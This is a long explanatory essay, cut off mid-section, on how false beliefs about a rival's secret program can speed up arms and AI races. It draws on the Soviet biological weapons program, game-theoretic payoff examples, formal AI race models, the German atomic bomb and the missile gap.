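# How mistaken beliefs about a rival's secret program can accelerate an AI race

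## What happened to the American and Soviet biological weapons programs after 1969?

In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence for fear that a rival will do so first. Much of the work is secret, so each competitor acts on beliefs about the others that may be wrong. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union held such a mistaken belief, at least in part, about biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or their poisons to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. The United States gave up its program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons while secretly building the largest program in the world, and superiors told many of its scientists that the American program was still running. Historians disagree about how much that false belief contributed to the Soviet build-up. The sequence of events is better established,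 although most of the Soviet documents remain secret and outsiders rely heavily on scientists who defected or who talked after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

### The American renunciation

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the Soviet program to a secret decree of 1928, fifteen years before the United States set up its own. By the late 1960s, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American program had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. The Soviet program had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, claimed that it had achieved so little that the military command considered closing it.

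On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. He confined future work to defense, asked the Pentagon for plans to dispose of existing stocks, and backed a British proposal for a treaty (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The decision followed the first full review of the subject at presidential level, which Nixon said the White House had ordered because "what we don't know usually causes more fear than what we do know."

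The same day, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, signed a secret order implementing the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. The order limited the program to defensive research and development, such as immunization and safety measures, but still permitted research into the offensive side of biological agents where necessary to determine what defenses the country needed. This exception is reasonable, since designing a vaccine or a detector requires knowing what an attacker might use. But it also meant that American laboratories would keep handling dangerous organisms, and that a suspicious foreign observer would keep seeing them do it.

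In February 1970 the administration extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed the American stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). It also converted the facilities to other uses.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had submitted a draft treaty to the disarmament talks in Geneva in July 1969, four months before Nixon spoke. The Soviet Union resisted it at first, arguing that governments should ban chemical and biological weapons together. The U.S. Department of State, in a short history published with the treaty text, dates the change of position to 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies introduced a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts. The United Nations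 General Assembly commended the result in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Soviet Union ratified it on 11 February 1975, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification, or any weapons or equipment for delivering them. They had nine months to destroy what they held or divert it to peaceful uses.

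The treaty's wording does not list forbidden organisms. Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law who wrote the United Nations' introductory note on the treaty, calls its standard a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. Under it, a government may keep a culture of a lethal bacterium to test a vaccine, but may not keep it for use in a bomb or grow far more of it than any vaccine could require.

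Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. They did delete these provisions, but the British wording was narrower than this summary suggests. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reproduces the draft of 10 July 1969. The draft banned only research "aimed at production" of agents for which there was no peaceful justification. It provided for an investigation after a complaint, with which every party had a duty to cooperate, but not for routine visits to laboratories.

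Under the original British draft, a country that believed an enemy had attacked it with biological weapons could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A country that only suspected another of secretly making such weapons had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each held a veto. The final treaty sends every complaint to the Council. A British minister told Parliament that the main losses from the original draft were the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's role in complaints about use (Hansard, 1971). The Soviet Union went on to break the treaty by secretly developing and producing biological weapons, and the British procedure would probably have given other governments little more help in dealing with that breach than the final treaty did. The draft's research clause might have mattered more, at least as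 a legal standard.

Other arms control treaties of the period had ways to check compliance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agreements limiting American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites, radars and other sensors that let each side monitor the other from outside its territory. As Tuzmukhamedov notes, the BWC had no equivalent. Its parties agreed to consult one another about problems and could then file a complaint.

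### Offensive and defensive work

Offensive biological work aims to make a usable weapon by choosing an agent, improving it, producing it in quantity and fitting it to a means of delivery. Defensive work aims to protect people with vaccines, treatments, detectors, protective clothing and decontamination. The BWC prohibits only offensive work.

Offensive and defensive research on biological weapons share much of the same laboratory work. Testing a vaccine requires having the live organism and exposing animals to it the way an enemy would expose soldiers. According to Zilinskas, one formal objective of the Soviet defensive program was to assess the damage that an enemy's various preparations could do to the Soviet Union. A weapons designer would want to run much the same study. Soviet institutes pursued both kinds of research, often in the same building.

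The equipment also reveals little about a laboratory's purpose. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a 2025 comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, points out that ordinary medical and agricultural laboratories use the same apparatus, and that the fermenters used to grow bacteria for weapons also make medicines, dairy products and alcohol. The buildings have few features that a satellite could detect. Even inspectors inside have trouble telling peaceful work from military work, though Smithson adds that United Nations inspectors in Iraq managed it after the 1991 Gulf War, despite determined concealment.

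Defensive and offensive work differ mostly in scale and intention. Outsiders can sometimes estimate scale if they get close enough to see how much a plant can produce, but they have to infer intention. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and several villages. Zilinskas describes the source as a production plant that supplied biological weapons. At the time, American officials accused Moscow of violating the BWC, and some Western scientists doubted the charge. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, one of their arguments was that the anthrax could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. They were wrong about the facility, but their argument was reasonable given the evidence then public.

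### The Soviet expansion

According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the offensive program at the very end of 1971. Smithson also dates a secret decree to that year. Zilinskas places the decision sometime between 1969 and 1971, but elsewhere in the same paper refers to 1972. The date affects what the Soviet leaders could have been reacting to. If they decided at the end of 1971, they had had two years to study Nixon's announcement, and they approved the expansion within weeks of the General Assembly's vote on the treaty. If they decided in 1969 or 1970, they may have done so before they had much chance to see whether the Americans meant it. The end of 1971 has more support as the date, but nobody outside the Russian archives has seen records of the deliberations.

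The new Soviet program aimed to apply genetic engineering, then a very new technique, to weapons. It created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise and did sell veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. Zilinskas dates the top-secret edict ordering its establishment to 1971, while Smithson dates its founding decree to 1973. They could both be right if the organization took two years to set up. The 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff, the military office in charge of biological weapons, paid for Biopreparat, supervised its work and supplied most of its staff.

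Smithson estimates that the whole Soviet program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Her breakdown, which draws partly on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, is roughly as follows.

| Part of the program | Facilities or institutes | Staff in weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 |
| Ministry of Defense | a dozen or so | about 15,000 |
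| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | about a dozen | no separate figure |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | no separate figure |

These numbers are uncertain. The facilities add up to more than seventy, well above the total that both Smithson and Leitenberg give, so the categories probably overlap or include institutes that did weapons work only occasionally. The 65,000 figure is a single count, and much of the information behind it came from people who were each kept from seeing the rest of the program. Even half that number would have been a very large program.

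The Soviet program also had a test site on an island in the Aral Sea and, by Leitenberg's count, at least seven or eight plants ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed near. Standby plants let a country keep a large offensive capability without an equally large stockpile that others could find. The whole program was illegal from March 1975, when the BWC took effect.

### Exposure, 1989 to 1992

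The Soviet program stayed secret for most of two decades. Politburo papers show that Soviet leaders were discussing it by November 1986, under the euphemism "special problems", and were considering whether to destroy the stockpiles while keeping everything else. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected during a business trip to Britain. In an interview with The Spectator (1993), Pasechnik said he defected because he was disgusted with the work and wanted to help stop it.

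Leitenberg dates the defection to late October 1989, and CISSM (2013), the University of Maryland center where he worked, also gives October. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the program with Leitenberg, gives March. October seems more likely. The date affects how quickly the West appears to have acted, because the British and American governments delivered a joint protest to Moscow in mid-March 1990, less than five months after an October defection but a year after a March one.

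Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its biological weapons program. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, admitted in 1992 that the country had run an offensive program in breach of the treaty, and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visits. Talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996, and the Ministry of Defense laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

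Moscow later withdrew the admission. According to Zilinskas, the official position since Vladimir Putin came to power has been that the Soviet Union carried out only defensive research, which the BWC permits. Because so much of the work could have served either offensive or defensive purposes, outsiders would find this claim harder to refute than a denial that the laboratories existed.

Recruits to the Soviet program were also told that their work was defensive. Smithson reports that they typically arrived to study the biology of some virus or bacterium and learned more only as they received higher clearances. At the second level, they heard that their research would serve solely to protect the country against an aggressive American biological weapons program. Only at the third did they learn that their own work was offensive. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed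 all recalled compulsory briefings in which the KGB, the security service, told them more bluntly that the Americans were developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them found this message crude. Nixon had publicly ended the American program, yet the KGB was still telling the scientists building its Soviet counterpart that it was active.

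## How can a false belief about a rival speed up a race?

The KGB's claim that the United States had an active program may have contributed to the Soviet build-up, or it may only have justified the work to the people doing it. A false belief can cause a build-up only under certain conditions, which political scientists and game theorists have worked out in some detail.

A false belief can speed up a race when a government wrongly concludes that a rival is secretly building a weapon. The government decides to build the weapon too, or to build it sooner or in greater numbers than planned. The rival notices signs of this, such as new laboratories, a jump in spending or scientists who stop publishing. It can't tell what the work is for, so it starts or enlarges a program of its own. By the time the first government discovers that program, the rival really is building the weapon, and the government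 concludes that its original belief was correct.

This sequence can stop at any step. The leaders who decide may not hold the belief, or may have other reasons to build. The rival may not notice the program, or may notice it and choose not to respond. In the Soviet case, the sequence seems to have stopped after the decision to build. Outsiders saw little of the program, and the United States did not rebuild its own arsenal, even after the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. If the false belief mattered, it sped up only the Soviet side.

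### The security dilemma and misperception

The rival's response is the part that political scientists have studied most, under the name of the security dilemma. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry about that navy whatever the British intended.

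Governments make the dilemma worse when they fail to see it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rivals know this too, so if they object or arm in reply, it concludes that they are planning an attack. Jervis quotes an exchange from 1949, when the Senate was considering the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Acheson apparently did not consider that an innocent Soviet Union might also be frightened.

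The security dilemma can arise even when everyone knows what weapons exist. Everyone could count the British ships, but they disagreed about what Britain might do with them. When a program is secret, a government can also be wrong about whether the weapon exists.

Jervis (1968) explained in *Hypotheses on Misperception* why such mistakes last. People fit new information to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and their confidence is high. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed subjects some playing cards with the suit colors reversed. The subjects took longer to recognize these cards than ordinary ones, and some at first mistook them for ordinary cards.

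Jervis did not think this habit was necessarily irrational. Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and the other state may have planted some of it, so a leader who changed course with every report would be easy to fool. Still, Jervis thought leaders err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too quickly. Suspicion of a secret program is especially hard to dislodge, because someone who is sure that a rival is cheating may take a search that finds nothing as a sign that the rival is good at hiding.

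### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show when a false belief changes a decision. Two governments each choose whether to race to build a weapon or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the governments.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 8 | 4 |

The government does not know whether its rival is secretly racing. Let q be the probability the government assigns to that. On average, restraint is worth 10(1 − q), or 10 − 10q, and racing is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q, or 8 − 4q. Restraint is therefore the better choice when q is below one third.

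Suppose the government starts with q at 0.2. Restraint is worth 8 and racing 7.2, so it holds back. Then its intelligence service passes on a false report, and q rises to 0.4. Restraint is now worth 6 and racing 6.4, so it races. The rival is in fact still holding back, so the government gets 8 instead of the 10 it would have got by restraining. If the rival has the same payoffs and finds out, it will race too, because 4 is better than 0, and both sides will get 4. Exposing the false report at that stage would not end the race, because the rival really is racing.

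If racing alone is worth 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 12 − 8q, which is 2 + 2q more than restraint. This margin is positive for every value of q, so the government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, and correcting its belief would not change its decision.

Game theorists call the version with 8 a Stag Hunt, in which everyone's first choice is for all to cooperate, and the version with 12 a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would most like to cheat while the other keeps its word. Jervis adds that if the two sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma expect to keep facing this choice indefinitely, they can treat it much like a Stag Hunt, because each would give up the power to cheat if the other did too. Beliefs about the rival then matter again. But a weapon that settled the rivalry for good would leave no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

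How much a country would lose by being cheated also matters, and Jervis thought fear of being cheated was the main driver of the security dilemma. If restraining while the rival races is worth 2 instead of 0, the threshold for q rises from one third to one half, and the false report no longer changes the decision. If it is worth −4, the threshold falls to one fifth, and the government is close to racing before any report arrives. A country that can survive being cheated for a while can wait for better evidence.

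Most of the argument over racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is about which of these payoffs is correct. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race resembles a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They say a race would risk a war between great powers, the loss of control over the AI and, in the country that won, a dangerous concentration of power. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With those numbers, a government should hold back unless it is almost 90 percent sure that its rival is racing, so most false reports could not start a race.

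Another example in the same paper leaves much more room for error. The United States, on the verge of superintelligence, estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, which it considers just as bad as losing control. By these estimates, going ahead is the smaller risk. But if the true figure for China were 5 percent, the United States would have taken the larger risk because of a mistake about its rival.

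Even accurate beliefs may not be enough to stop a race, because two rivals could know each other's plans and still feel threatened. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, separates rivalries that rest on mistrust, which better understanding could ease, from what he calls a "deep" security dilemma. In a deep one, both sides would give up any hope of expansion in return for safety, but changes in technology or relative power make it impossible for both to be safe.

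### Formal models of technology races

The worked example treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. Researchers who build formal models of technology races usually assume the teams are already racing and ask how many precautions they will drop to win. They have also asked whether the teams would be safer if they knew more about one another.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its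 own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

A high μ means skill counts for a lot compared with cutting corners. The model has a separate solution for each of three states of knowledge. For each one, the table gives the level of precautions, which cannot exceed 1, and the chance of disaster calculated from the formulas for a race between two teams. In the formulas, n is the number of teams.

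| What teams know | Precautions | Disaster risk if e = 1, μ = 2 | Disaster risk if e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ en | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Own capability ÷ (en − e + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead ÷ e | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind gains little, on average, from taking risks. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones take risks, so a disaster requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know one another's strength, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. As skill becomes more important, two teams are more likely to be close together than to be both weak, so full knowledge becomes more dangerous than teams knowing only their own strength. Full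 knowledge is the safer of these two conditions when there is little enmity and skill plays a small role.

No team in this model believes anything false, but a false belief is easy to add. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead and still finish first. If it leads by 0.8 but thinks it leads by only 0.2, it will take precautions of 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20 to 80 percent. Telling this leader the truth would make everyone safer, but the truth can also increase the danger if two teams that each thought they were comfortably ahead learn that they are nearly tied.

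*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is what the paper calls decisiveness. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and when m is very large, even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain.

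Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a state a bigger advantage. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger when decisiveness is low or moderate, so states that know each other's capabilities are then safer than states that know only their own. Open information is more dangerous only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch comes when m, which measures decisiveness, is about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 percent.

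They also considered races in which the eventual loser runs risky tests along the way. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions. On false beliefs, they cite Stafford and co-authors, who found that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and raise the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose historical examples that fit their theory. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind and hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not race to match a program whose progress they could not see. The paper's history is less careful than its mathematics. It dates the Sverdlovsk anthrax release to 1982, but the release happened in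 1979.

Both models leave out the decision to start a race. Every team is already racing and can choose only how carefully to proceed. The models are useful for judging whether to reveal information during a race, but they cannot show that a false belief would start one.

### The German atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb did so because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Germany did have a nuclear research program. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the American effort in October 1941, and it grew into the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4 percent of the country's economic output in 1944.

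The feared German crash program to build an atomic bomb never existed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against one in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers.

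The American belief about the German bomb program looks more reasonable given the order of events. Roosevelt approved the American project eight months before Hitler turned down the German one, so the Americans were guessing at a decision that the Germans had not yet made. The belief became false in mid-1942, but nobody in Washington knew.

The American bomb program continued after it became clear that Germany did not have one. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned that there was no German bomb program to deter, and he resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August, although Japan had no serious nuclear program either. By then the project had acquired another purpose, ending the war in the Pacific, and most of the money had been spent. In terms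 of the worked example, the payoffs had changed. A government that has paid for most of a weapon gives up more by stopping than one that has yet to begin, so it may want to finish regardless of what its rival is doing.

Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, later regretted it. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him in Newsweek in 1947 as saying that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." This is good evidence that the belief that Germany might succeed mattered to one scientist, and probably to many. It is weaker evidence about the government, which had other reasons to want the bomb during a world war.

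The rival that responded was the Soviet Union. Its spies stole much of the American design, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that without the American effort there would have been no secrets to steal, and that the Soviet bomb would have come later. If so, the United States sped up a race with the Soviet Union by acting on a mistaken belief about a different enemy.

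### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. They feared a Soviet first strike could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

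American intelligence agencies disagreed about the numbers. A declassified CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists their 1960 forecasts. In September 1961, with much better evidence, the agencies issued a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares the forecasts with the new estimate.

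| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Many later accounts say that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The figure comes from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats it. The declassified text instead gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, and the low end allows for a Soviet Union that could fire only a token salvo from "a few launchers." The United States had about forty missiles, so it was ahead by either count.

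American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because they expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM in large numbers. By September 1961 they thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few, because the missile was too cumbersome, and to wait for a better one. Threat inflation probably also played a part. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, while the Army and Navy had been much closer to the truth. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the missile gap became a prominent issue in the 1960 election campaign while the Air Force and the CIA held separate estimates. He had not known this at the time.

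American missile building continued after the correction. In his September speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines. He thought the Soviet Union was probably not seeking the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called that question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended. He said planners had to assume "a worst plausible case." This comes close to the version of the worked example in which the government's estimate of its rival no longer affects its choice.

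A more charitable explanation is that the United States kept building because it had learned only that the danger would come later. The September estimate corrected the number of Soviet missiles, but it still concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The Air Force thought that even the new figures were too low.

The Soviet Union did catch up. In March 1963 American analysts judged that Moscow was not trying to match American numbers but was "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963)). By October 1972 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers. This is consistent with the last step of the process, in which a rival responds to a build-up that a false belief had encouraged, but it does not prove that the step occurred. The 1961 estimate already described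 a new Soviet missile on the way, so Soviet numbers would have risen anyway, though perhaps not as far.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case in which openness would have slowed the race, because the United States hurried in the mistaken belief that it was behind. That seems right for the years before 1961, but their model does not explain why American leaders kept building after that, when they knew they were ahead.

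### Is this only hindsight?

People remember the German bomb and the missile gap because the fears turned out to be wrong, which makes them a poor sample of how governments judge their rivals. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take much longer than it did. A few years after the missile gap, McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 700 ICBM launchers by fiscal year 1968, up from an earlier forecast of 514 to 582 (McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they were determined not to repeat the spiral of fear they blamed for the First World War. Anyone who trusted the Soviet Union to honor the Biological Weapons Convention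 was also badly mistaken.

People who turn out to be wrong don't necessarily reason worse than people who turn out to be right. Jervis observes that a false view may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one, or more. He compares Winston Churchill with Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Churchill was right about the Nazis, but he fitted each piece of news to his existing opinion just as Chamberlain did.

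A government may also be right to prepare for something it thinks unlikely. In the worked example, suppose that being caught without the weapon is worth −100 instead of 0, which is not absurd if only Hitler has an atomic bomb. The threshold for q then falls below 2 percent. The scientists who wrote to Roosevelt only needed to think a German bomb was possible, not probable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an essay warning against mistaken races, accepts that they were right to press for the project in 1942 with the intelligence they had.

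The objection is convincing about how these programs began but much less so about why they continued. By the end of 1944 there was no longer good reason to fear a German bomb, and from September 1961 the American government had its own estimate that the missile gap did not exist. The objection also shows only that the decisions were reasonable, and a reasonable mistake can start a race as easily as a foolish one.

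It is harder to show that a mistaken belief made a difference than to show that it existed, and *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) treats these as separate problems. In the case of the missile gap, historians can show that the belief was false and that the build-up followed it, but they cannot test whether the United States would still have built 1,000 Minuteman launchers if the 1958 estimate had been better. The same difficulty applies to the Soviet biological program, where much less of the record is open.

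Governments can spend money and effort on finding out what a rival is doing before they commit themselves. The worked example gives a rough idea of what that is worth. At q = 0.4, the government's best choice is to race, for an average of 6.4. If it could learn the truth first, it would hold back in the 60 percent of cases in which the rival does and race in the other 40 percent, for an average of 7.6. The information is therefore worth 1.2, more than the 0.4 difference between the two choices without it. If racing while the rival holds back is worth 12, the information is worth nothing, because the government would race whatever it learned.

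## Why did Soviet officials believe that the American program continued?

Soviet officials who believed in 1969 that the United States was making biological weapons were right. The American program had existed since 1943. According to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, the Soviet Union had known about American field tests from 1949 on, including large ones over the Pacific in the 1960s. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret decree that reviewed what it saw as an extensive and successful American effort in chemical and biological warfare, and ordered Soviet preparations to match. Zilinskas quotes a description of the decree from *Polyakov's Run* (2000), by Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst. Garthoff could not obtain the text but found an entry for it in the index of the Central Committee's closed files.

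The belief that the American program continued became false only as the Americans carried out Nixon's order, between 1970 and 1972. It is therefore easier to explain how the belief arose than why so few people in Moscow gave it up. Generals, spies and laboratory scientists saw different evidence, so they had different reasons for holding on to the belief.

### Distrust of Nixon's order

The Americans disposed of their biological weapons in front of American and foreign reporters, but Soviet officials, including a delegation that toured the former laboratories in 1972, seemed unimpressed. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet account, which Russian officials still use, was that the United States closed its known laboratories but handed the weapons work to universities and to biotechnology and chemical companies.

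The suspicion that contractors were continuing the work had some basis in fact, and destroying a stockpile could not disprove it. The Army told Congress in 1977 that its program before 1969 had involved 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 contracts with 181 companies. An analyst in Moscow who knew of even a few of these contracts could reasonably ask what the contractors were doing now. Nixon's order also let government laboratories keep studying the offensive aspects of biological agents where defense required it.

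Soviet propaganda had prepared the public to believe accusations about American biological weapons. From 1949, Moscow repeatedly accused the United States of using them, most famously in the Korean War. The accusations were fabricated, and Leitenberg's slides cite Central Committee documents from the spring of 1953 that explain the fraud. Soviet leaders at the time knew this, but newspaper readers did not, and a young microbiologist who joined the weapons program in the 1970s would have grown up with the stories.

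Officials who knew about the Soviet program had another reason for distrust. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports a talk in which Leitenberg discussed the Soviet conviction that the Americans must be violating the treaty. Wellerstein attributes this conviction to mirror imaging, meaning that the Soviets expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves. This is plausible, since the Soviet Union signed the BWC about four months after its leaders had approved the expansion of their own program, so they knew that a government could sign the treaty while planning to violate it. But Wellerstein cites no Soviet official who reasoned this way, and the explanation could apply only to the small group who knew that their own country was cheating.

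### American publications

Soviet weapons scientists had long learned from what Americans published. Theodor Rosebury, who had directed a laboratory in the wartime American program, wrote a long article on biological warfare in 1947 and a book in 1949. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed called these the main reason that the Soviet government strengthened its program in the 1950s. Jacquard Rothschild, a former American general, published an article in 1959 and a book in 1964 that made the weapons look powerful. Both men wrote while the United States had a program or soon after it had run a large one, so Soviet readers had good grounds for treating open American writing as a guide to secret American work.

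In November 1970, a year after Nixon's announcement, the journal of the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College printed "Ethnic Weapons" as its lead article. Carl Larson, a physician, discussed the history and desirability of weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. An American officer could read this as one doctor's speculation, but in the Soviet Union, such an article in a military journal would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas, who credits this point to Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist on the Soviet military, thinks that Soviet officers probably took the American article as a sign of official approval too.

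The most important officer was General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the Soviet program and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas says that the article "undoubtedly" reached Smirnov and that he probably used it to argue that Nixon had lied, but no document shows this. The article could have influenced the leadership's decision to expand the program if they made it at the end of 1971, but it appeared too late if they decided in 1969 or early 1970.

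Zilinskas pairs Larson's article with one that two retired Soviet generals published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1977. They wrote that American work on "genetic weapons" had been going on for a long time, and they cited Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970. Zilinskas writes as if Smirnov had both articles, but one published in 1977 cannot have influenced a decision made in 1971. It is better evidence of how Soviet officers used American sources. Both of the projects that Zilinskas quotes from it date from the 1960s, when the United States openly had a biological weapons program. The generals treated this real research as a sign that the American work was continuing.

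Soviet scientists could read the same kind of news without seeing a weapon in it. The biochemist Aleksandr Baev recalled in a memoir that he had noticed an American genetics paper in *Nature* in November 1969 and a report that Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics in the 1971 budget. He took them as signs that biology was about to advance. According to Leitenberg's slides, Baev was also one of four scientists who signed a 1971 memorandum urging the Central Committee to apply the new genetics to weapons. Another signer, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a scientific adviser to the Politburo. Zilinskas suggests that Ovchinnikov could have won over the leadership by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. Generals who depended on such advisers would have heard about American biology mainly as a threat.

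### The FBI and Army deception

American agencies also deliberately told the Soviet Union that the program continued. In the 1960s the FBI and the Army used at least two very different agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research.

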